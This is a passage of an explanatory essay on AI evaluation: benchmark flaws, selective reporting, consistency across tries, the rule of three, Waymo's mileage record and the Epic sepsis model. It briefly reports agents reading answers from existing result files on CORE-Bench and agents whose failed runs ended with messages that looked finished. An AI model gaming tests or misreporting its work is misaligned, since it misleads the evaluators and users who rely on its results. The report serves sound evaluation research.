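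Outsiders can rarely prove that test material leaked into a model's training data, because few companies publish that data. Answers that an agent can find during the test also inflate scores, but they are easier to detect. When Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs of agents on CORE-Bench Hard, the 45-task predecessor of their test, they found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. On some, an agent could read the answer in an existing file of the paper's results instead of rerunning the code. They also found 15 tasks with other errors, such as wrong answer keys. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

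In this case the shortcuts were not the main reason for the high scores. After Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, the best agent scored 100%. Most agents also did well on 19 further tasks, mainly from fields the original test did not cover. The intervals are wide with only 19 tasks, but agents that had merely exploited shortcuts should have done much worse.

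Developers can also fit a system to a test without leaking anything. If they run the same test every week and fix whatever fails, the score will rise faster than performance on new tasks. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, partly to prevent this.

### Selective reporting

A company can exaggerate a program's accuracy by publishing only its best result, even if every published number is true. Suppose it tests ten versions of a program, each on a different sample of 200 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 91%. By chance alone, the best of the ten will score about 94% on average. If the company publishes only that score, its customers will expect about six errors per hundred cases, when the true rate is nine.

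Test settings can make a much larger difference. An agent's language model reaches its tools through software called a scaffold. When Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with two scaffolds at the same reasoning setting, it scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. They published both results, but a seller could choose one and report it as the accuracy of GPT-5.4. Reasoning effort matters too. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 met the strictest standard of consistency on 68% of question families at maximum effort and on 35% at low effort, which is cheaper to run.

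When a benchmark saves only one run of a task, the recorded result depends partly on chance. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran tasks for which a benchmark had recorded one result. For one agent, nearly a quarter of the variation in recorded scores came from which run the benchmark had saved. When results changed, recorded successes tended to get worse and recorded failures better. The average over all tasks barely moved, so the benchmark's overall score did not show how much individual results varied between runs.

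Companies also choose which properties to report, and language model developers seldom report calibration. When they leave it out, a buyer can't tell whether they measured it and got a bad result or never measured it.

### Averages that hide weak groups

Suppose the program classifies skin lesions, and 20 of the 200 patients had dark skin. It could have been right for 176 of the other 180 patients (98%) and only 12 of these 20 (60%) and still scored 94.0%. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the difference but leave its size uncertain, because the interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 39% to 78%. The company would need to test many more patients with dark skin to measure the program's accuracy for them precisely.

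*Humanity's First Exam* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen met the test's strictest standard on 69% of question families. That average combines 93% on mathematics and following rules with 48% on vision, which includes counting objects and reading text in pictures.

People may misjudge where an AI system is weak. Before Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found hard, their human volunteers scored highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The models scored lowest on vision and highest on mathematics. The human and model scores come from different sets of questions, so only their order is comparable. But a manager who checks an AI system's work mainly where a person would struggle could easily check the wrong cases.

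### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Accuracy usually describes a single try. If a task has eight steps and any error spoils the result, a system with an independent 96% chance of success on each step has a 0.96⁸, or about 72%, chance of completing the task correctly.

Independence between repeated answers is a strong assumption, however. A system could average 96% by always answering the same 96% of questions correctly and always failing the rest. Asking it each question eight times would give eight right answers for 96% of the questions. A hospital could learn to keep certain cases away from such a system, which it can't do if the system fails on different cases each time.

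*Humanity's First Exam* measures both kinds of performance. Its questions are grouped into families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, layout or similar details but require the same skill. For each question, Kelly and colleagues used six answers to estimate the chance that four tries would all be right. If c of n answers are right, the estimate for k tries is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five right answers out of six, the estimate for four tries is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates the chance on average.

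They then multiplied the estimates for the four questions in a family to get the chance of 16 right answers in 16 tries, four at each question. The table shows the results for the five best models. The last column is calculated from the first, assuming that every try was independent.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
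| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

The models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The drop is large, but much smaller than it would be if errors were independent, because the models tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra lost only 0.3 points when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. Most of its inconsistency appeared between versions of a question. Asking a slightly different version of a question is therefore a better check on such a model than repeating the same one.

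A model that failed one version of a question was only a little more likely to fail the others, so it usually had the skill the question required. Some versions were hard for nearly every model. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, compared with 11 to the other three versions combined.

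Wrong answers often came without a warning. By one AI judge's count, Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of the failed cases it examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second AI judge gave lower figures but the same order. Neither judge looked at right answers, so these figures don't show whether the models expressed doubt more often when they were wrong.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes the test much harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how often these models fail at everyday tasks. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the final original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models scored on single tries. The volunteers didn't get 16 tries at a family, and they might well have scored below 86% if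 they had.

### Consistency in AI agents

Inconsistency does more harm when a system takes actions than when it only answers questions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with a program playing the customer. Success depended on the final state of the company's records, so an agent failed if it made the right change but also altered something it should have left alone. Each agent tried every task 20 times.

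Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single tries, but on only 47.5% of tasks did it succeed all 20 times. On the same two measures, the open model Kimi-K3 scored 57.4% and 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, also an open model, completed 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes, so an employee reading the final message could have thought the job was done.

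*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found much better consistency among leading models on 467 tasks that involved long chains of software commands. Requiring success in all five runs lowered their scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points compared with a single run. The score of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell by 26.3 points. Succeeding in all of five runs is easier than succeeding in all of 20, and the tasks differ, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. But they show that a buyer can't subtract one standard amount from a reported accuracy figure to account for inconsistency.

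Which agent is better can depend on whether someone checks the work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude. A team that can test several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude, while one that will use the first attempt unchecked has reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra, even though Claude earned full marks in a slightly higher share of runs (26.6% against 23.4%).

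A stable average score is not evidence that a model behaves consistently. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most from run to run, yet its overall score was the most stable of any model's because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Keller and colleagues' statistical models can separate variation between questions from variation within each question. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent on one set than on the other.

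Wording is another source of inconsistency. Most agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues deliberately caused technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task and does not always choose the same one.

A few runs are a poor basis for predicting a long series. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, simple extrapolation predicts that it will also succeed 60 times out of 60. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tested such estimates against longer records. With ten trials per task, simple extrapolation was off by an average of 12 percentage points in estimating the chance of 60 straight successes. A method that pooled information across tasks reduced the error to about five points. Proving that failures are very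 rare takes far more than ten trials.

### What better reporting looks like

The company could supply much of the missing information in a paragraph. It could report, for example, that it tested the program once on 200 patients from two hospitals that had no part in its development, with biopsy as the reference standard. The program found 36 of the 40 cancers (90%, interval 77% to 96%) and cleared 152 of the 160 healthy patients (95%, interval 90% to 97%). At a clinic where 1% of patients have cancer, about 15% of the patients it flagged would have the disease. The program's total is still 188 correct out of 200, but the hospital can now see that the evidence on missed cancers comes from only 40 people.

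Recent guidance asks for most of these details. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft that NIST released in January 2026 on how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models. In response, researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They also wanted reports to include the variation on each task, the effect of rewording, and the worst failures as well as the average. They argue that nobody should present a single run as proof of a reliable capability.

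NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, adds advice on preparing a test. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they begin, use a power analysis to check that there are enough questions, and compare automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample of answers. It excludes how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still publish a misleading 94.0%.

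For agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the test starts and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Both rules make selective reporting harder. A company that has set a minimum of 90% sensitivity can't decide afterwards that specificity was what mattered. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses an agent's margin of error, which should reflect variation among attempts, tasks and scenarios. Without that margin, readers can't tell whether a gap of a few percentage points between two agents is due to chance.

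*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a NIST draft from August 2026, also proposes a four-stage method for organisations that want to design tests around their own goals. Like the other guidance described here, it is voluntary.

NIST has begun running tests itself. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which started in July 2026, runs models on data that NIST keeps private, so developers can't train on the test items. Organisations can contribute data or submit models. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests:

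| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading images used to control quantum dots (tiny electronic devices) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking genetic variants in images | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

With 10,000 independent trials, the interval around an accuracy of 94.0% would be about 93.5% to 94.4%, so even a test this large would barely justify reporting the decimal place. The third measure, a detection cost function, normally weights missed events and false alarms separately, which suits tasks where one is much worse than the other.

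NIST (2026) promises to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme is still very small and launched with results from one model. Its test data is private, so outsiders can't inspect the answer key. Outside researchers were able to find the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench because that test was public. AITE will depend on NIST and its data providers to find such errors.

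NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. NIST hopes some generalization will become possible once AITE has many more tests.

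## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Even 10,000 trials, as in the largest of NIST's new tests, are too few to measure rare but deadly errors. A program that made no dangerous errors in 10,000 trials could still make one about every 3,300 uses. At a hospital that used it 100 times a day, that would be nearly one dangerous error a month. Ruling out much rarer errors takes far more trials, and for some systems more than anyone could run.

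### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails in a share p of cases and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such trials.

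The same reasoning works when the program fails during the test. The chance of seeing at most one failure is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which is 5% when np is 4.74.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials to show less than 1% | Trials to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775 | 77,500 |

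Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before they start. If they plan 300 trials with no failures allowed, but extend the test to 475 trials when they see one failure, a program with a true failure rate of 1% will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A good program can easily fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2,850, 28 times better than the claim. A developer whose program is only a little better than the target therefore needs a larger test that allows some failures.

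### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers usually state the failure rate of a continuously running system per hour, so n becomes the number of hours tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the best-known target, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

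Testing alone would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, according to the rule of three. With 1,000 copies running day and night, that would take about 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for one copy of such a system to fail, or 114 years for a first failure among 10,000 copies.

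Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could shorten the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its developers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

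Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

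Littlewood and Strigini then asked how much confidence a perfect record justifies. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. For a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing.

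Both papers are about conventional software, but the arithmetic also applies to AI. Some reliability claims can still be tested. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who cite them for a fixed limit such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. A hospital network could plausibly check a diagnostic program on 30,000 patients, though establishing the right diagnosis for each would be expensive.

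### The driverless-car calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same method to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

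Real cars will sometimes fail, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20% and to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
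| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars. Waymo now reports that its commercial taxi service has driven a comparable distance, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is up from just over 220 million through March, according to Waymo (2026). At that rate, the service probably passed 275 million in July.

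That total alone doesn't answer the question about deaths. The requirement is 275 million miles only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo's main comparison also counts deaths together with serious injuries.

The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. According to the last row of the first table, three crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a rate of up to 0.029 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, about seven times that upper limit. A difference this large takes far fewer miles to establish than a 20% improvement.

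These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the crash lists and mileage so others can repeat the calculation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

### What the calculation assumes

Despite this record, some of Waymo's cars behaved dangerously on California freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three entered an active construction closure on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were controlling traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

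The mileage record was weak evidence about these situations because the rule of three applies only when trials take place under the conditions in which the system will be used. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its data come from cities with little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

A gap in the test conditions can matter more than the margin of error. Suppose a diagnostic program passes 3,000 trials, which supports a failure rate below 0.1%, but none of the patients is a child. If children make up 2% of the hospital's patients and the program fails on all of them, its real failure rate is at least 2%.

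The trials also have to be independent. Cars running the same software can all mishandle the same unfamiliar scene, so three cars entering the same closure suggests that their trips were not independent trials. A million miles on a few familiar routes therefore provides less information than a million miles on varied ones.

Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would have missed them. If testers catch only a share d of failures, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). If they miss half, 300 trials with no detected failures support a failure rate below 2% instead of 1%. This matters a lot for AI that writes reports or recommends treatment, because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

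Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the testing. Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May and resumed them gradually from late July. According to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the cars kept entering construction zones despite the company's corrections.

### Updates and new environments

The engineer Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the driving environment could invalidate earlier experience. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, so years of clean running by one version are, by themselves, weak evidence that the next will be reliable. Retraining a neural network adds to this problem because it can change outputs the developer didn't mean to change. In Miller and Blume's experiment, changing only the random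 seed changed individual risk estimates.

A developer's history of good updates provides only a little reassurance. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for someone who starts with no opinion, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt, after n successes in n attempts, at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful updates in a row, there would still be about an 8% chance that the next one falls short.

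Some evidence about an old version can carry over to a new one if testers compare the two directly. Whenever the new version fails, either the old one fails on the same case or the two give different answers. The new failure rate therefore can't exceed the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. If both versions give the same answer in 30,000 representative cases, testers can be 95% confident that the two disagree in less than about 1 in 10,000. If the bound on the old failure rate also has 95% confidence, the sum of the two bounds has at least 90%. Testers don't need to know the right answers to make this comparison, so it takes fairly little work. It works well for a small repair but not for an upgrade meant to change many answers.

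Testers can sometimes reweight existing test results to bound the failure rate in a new environment. Suppose a program has passed 3,000 trials on routine scans and 300 on emergency scans, giving upper bounds of 0.1% and 1% on its failure rates. The combined bound is 0.19% at a hospital where 10% of scans are emergencies and 0.55% at one where half are. This calculation is valid only if emergency scans at the second hospital are no harder than those in the test, so someone still has to check a sample of them.

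### Evidence beyond ordinary testing

Engineers usually know something about a new system before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them combine that evidence with test results. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the earlier evidence counts as extra hours without a failure. Suppose engineers want a 50% chance that a system will run for another million hours without failing, but they can test it for only 1,000. Even if it passes the test without a failure, they need earlier evidence worth 999,000 such hours, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the total. Relying this heavily on earlier evidence may be justified for a minor revision of a system with a long record. For a new system, engineers have to assume that earlier systems were similar enough, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

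Stress tests are useful for physical structures because a beam that holds twice its normal load should also hold the normal load. Software often has no equivalent of load, and its failures come from unusual combinations of inputs. Testing a program on deliberately difficult cases is still a good way to find faults, but the failure rate on those cases is not an estimate of how often the program will fail in use.

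Simulation can supply enormous numbers of trials, which helps most with systems that make few decisions. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that makes one decision a day could meet their strict target after about 1.3 years of testing if each trial took a tenth of a second. However, testers must also check each answer, which may take much longer than running the program.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that grades the answers are correct. If there is a 1% chance that a driving simulator omits an important hazard, no number of simulated miles without a failure can justify more than about 99% confidence in the result.

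Redundancy can give a system a very low calculated failure rate, but the calculation assumes that the redundant programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that this assumption needs as much proof as the original reliability claim. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every decision, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about once in 3 billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see one.

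Redundancy usually improves reliability, but multiplying the failure rates can greatly exaggerate the improvement. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone. The same probably applies to AI, since models from different companies often make the same confident errors.

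Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British guidance for nuclear power, as Littlewood and Strigini described it in 1993, never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Other safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for many systems. A hospital could use a simple dose limit to block dangerous prescriptions from an AI system, provided that the limit doesn't depend on the same faulty data.

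### Safety cases and gradual release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a stroke-detection program, the main claim might be that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 strokes at a certain hospital. Supporting claims, each needing its own evidence, would cover the test results, the similarity between the test patients and the hospital's own, the accuracy of the reference diagnoses, and what happens after an update.

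Waymo uses a safety case to justify deploying its cars without human drivers and applies separate approval rules to each software release. It treats its crash statistics as a later check on that process. For military systems, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends similar arguments, along with simulation, monitoring during operation, and further testing after acceptance.

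A safety case's main advantage is that outsiders can see and challenge the assumptions it depends on. But organising weak evidence doesn't make it strong. If a claim requires five independent assumptions, each 98% likely to be true, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

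Some engineers would rather drop the numbers and require good development practices. Aviation regulators had largely done this for software by the early 1990s, because they had no credible way to measure the very low failure rates involved. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice doesn't guarantee extreme reliability, and that the industry had collected little evidence on how well the practices work. Their criticism seems fair, since anyone who approves a system is implicitly judging how often it will fail, even if they don't write down a number.

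Gradual release gathers evidence from real use while limiting the harm from any failure. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests how long each stage should be. For someone with no other evidence, the next stage has a 90% chance of passing without a failure if it is a ninth as long as the failure-free record so far. After 9,000 uses without a failure, that would mean 1,000 more before the next review.

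This approach exposes people to a system before anyone has demonstrated that it is reliable enough. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) considers whether small short-term risks could be worth larger gains later. The answer depends partly on how quickly someone can detect problems and stop the system. California regulators restricted Waymo's freeway service before any reported injury, but only after an earlier correction had failed. Waymo can't resume driverless freeway trips there until it shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, it is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

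## How medicine, drug manufacture and banking validate AI

A hospital's AI errors can be harder to count than Waymo's crashes, because the hospital may never learn that a program missed a case. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when independent researchers reported that it worked poorly at one of them. Rules for validating AI in medicine, drug manufacture and banking are meant to catch such problems earlier. Many are still drafts or recommendations, and two of the most important do not cover generative AI, which produces text or images.

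### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model uses a hospital's electronic records to give each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, the records company that released the model in 2018, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of only 0.63 for the model. The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, but only 843 of those (about 12%) involved sepsis, and it missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

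Random alerts in the same number of hospitalizations would have caught about 463 cases, so the model's scores contained some information. But doctors had already treated most of the patients the model caught. They had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 843 cases.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that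 matters to patients.

The start time matters because a model can easily predict a doctor's next step from the doctor's last one. The original model used antibiotics as an input. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment, when a warning would be most useful.

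Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original there. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures held up well. To compare the health systems, the researchers chose the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

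| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages, but they are not probabilities. With these thresholds, a patient who scored 32 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A doctor who moved between these hospitals would have to relearn the scale.

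The 60% sensitivity does not cover the patients in the last column of the table. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the other 70% means catching about 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without the program, but a hospital that read only "60% sensitivity" would not know they had been left out.

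Two features of the study may have inflated the model's measured performance. All four health systems had first tuned it on their own patients. Staff could also see its alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis required orders for antibiotics and cultures, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which suggests the alerts' effect on orders was small.

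In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by testing the untuned second version on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston while it ran with its scores hidden from staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted each hospitalization once, by its highest relevant score. When they instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

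Counting each hospitalization once makes the model look better because it discards early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, typically under five hours, which left less time for false alarms. When Wong and colleagues scored every prediction, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Their hospitals had tuned the model, and the researchers did not average separate results for each hour, so the AUROCs are hard to compare. But only 3% to 5% of the high scores in their analysis were correct, about the same as the 4% near Boston. Nurses see individual alerts, so these percentages describe their experience much better than an AUROC of 0.86 does.

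By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### What the FDA asks of AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists the evidence that a company should submit for a device that uses AI. This guidance is a draft, and even the final version would not be binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. An earlier FDA list had made it a second-tier priority.

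The draft recommends that companies keep test data away from the people who develop the model and, in general, collect it at different sites. It suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. This would have greatly improved many past tests, but results from three sites can still be misleading. At three of the health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, 20% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A company that tested only at those three would have missed the 13% figure at Michigan.

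Companies should also describe how they established the right answers and how uncertain those answers are. If doctors decided them, the FDA wants to know how many doctors took part, what information they had, how often they disagreed and what happened to unclear cases. With this kind of information, buyers of the first sepsis model could have guessed that its AUROC was too high, because "sepsis" meant a billing code and "onset" meant the moment a doctor acted.

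The draft calls for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, hospital and equipment. Results from the sepsis model near Boston show why age is on that list. Patients over 69 accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases, but the AUROC for them was 0.75, compared with 0.86 overall, and about a third of those without sepsis triggered an alert. Among patients under 34, false alerts were rare, but the model detected only 35% of cases. The draft doesn't require enough patients in each group for a firm conclusion, unless the company makes a specific claim about that group.

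Where feasible, companies should also measure a device's repeatability and its reproducibility, meaning how much the output varies when the person or device changes. The Stockholm study tested reproducibility by scanning the same tumour slides on five machines. Some devices can't go through such tests because repeating the measurement would harm patients, for instance by exposing them to more radiation.

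A good model can still fail when a doctor uses it, so the draft distinguishes the accuracy of the device alone from the accuracy of the doctor and device together. For software that helps doctors interpret medical images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors interpret images with and without it. Usability tests check whether users notice the device's information, understand it and apply it correctly. A reader study should include cases in which the device is wrong, because physicians in the experiments described earlier often followed wrong advice.

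Companies should write down the study plan, sample size and success criteria before the test begins, and should not adjust the model after seeing the results. This makes selective reporting harder.

The draft gives much less attention to calibration. It lists calibration, along with discrimination, among the analyses that a device for predicting a patient's future health may need. A company could therefore follow much of the draft and still sell a model that, like NICE Framingham, ranks patients well but overstates their risk.

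Requirements for monitoring after sale are also limited. The draft warns that accuracy can fall as patients, diseases or input data change, and that testing before sale can't fully control this risk. It describes what a good monitoring plan contains, but the FDA generally doesn't require one for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, as most AI devices do. In that route, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Companies must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a missed sepsis alert may go unreported because no one recognizes it as a malfunction.

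Hospitals see only the public summary of a company's submission to the FDA, and past summaries have often left out basic information. Lin and colleagues reviewed the summaries for 691 AI devices in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. About 47% didn't report the study's design, 53% didn't give the training sample size, and 95% gave no demographic information. The FDA's reviewers may have seen evidence that the summaries left out, so these figures don't show that the testing was poor. But a hospital can't judge whether a device suits its patients without knowing who was in the test.

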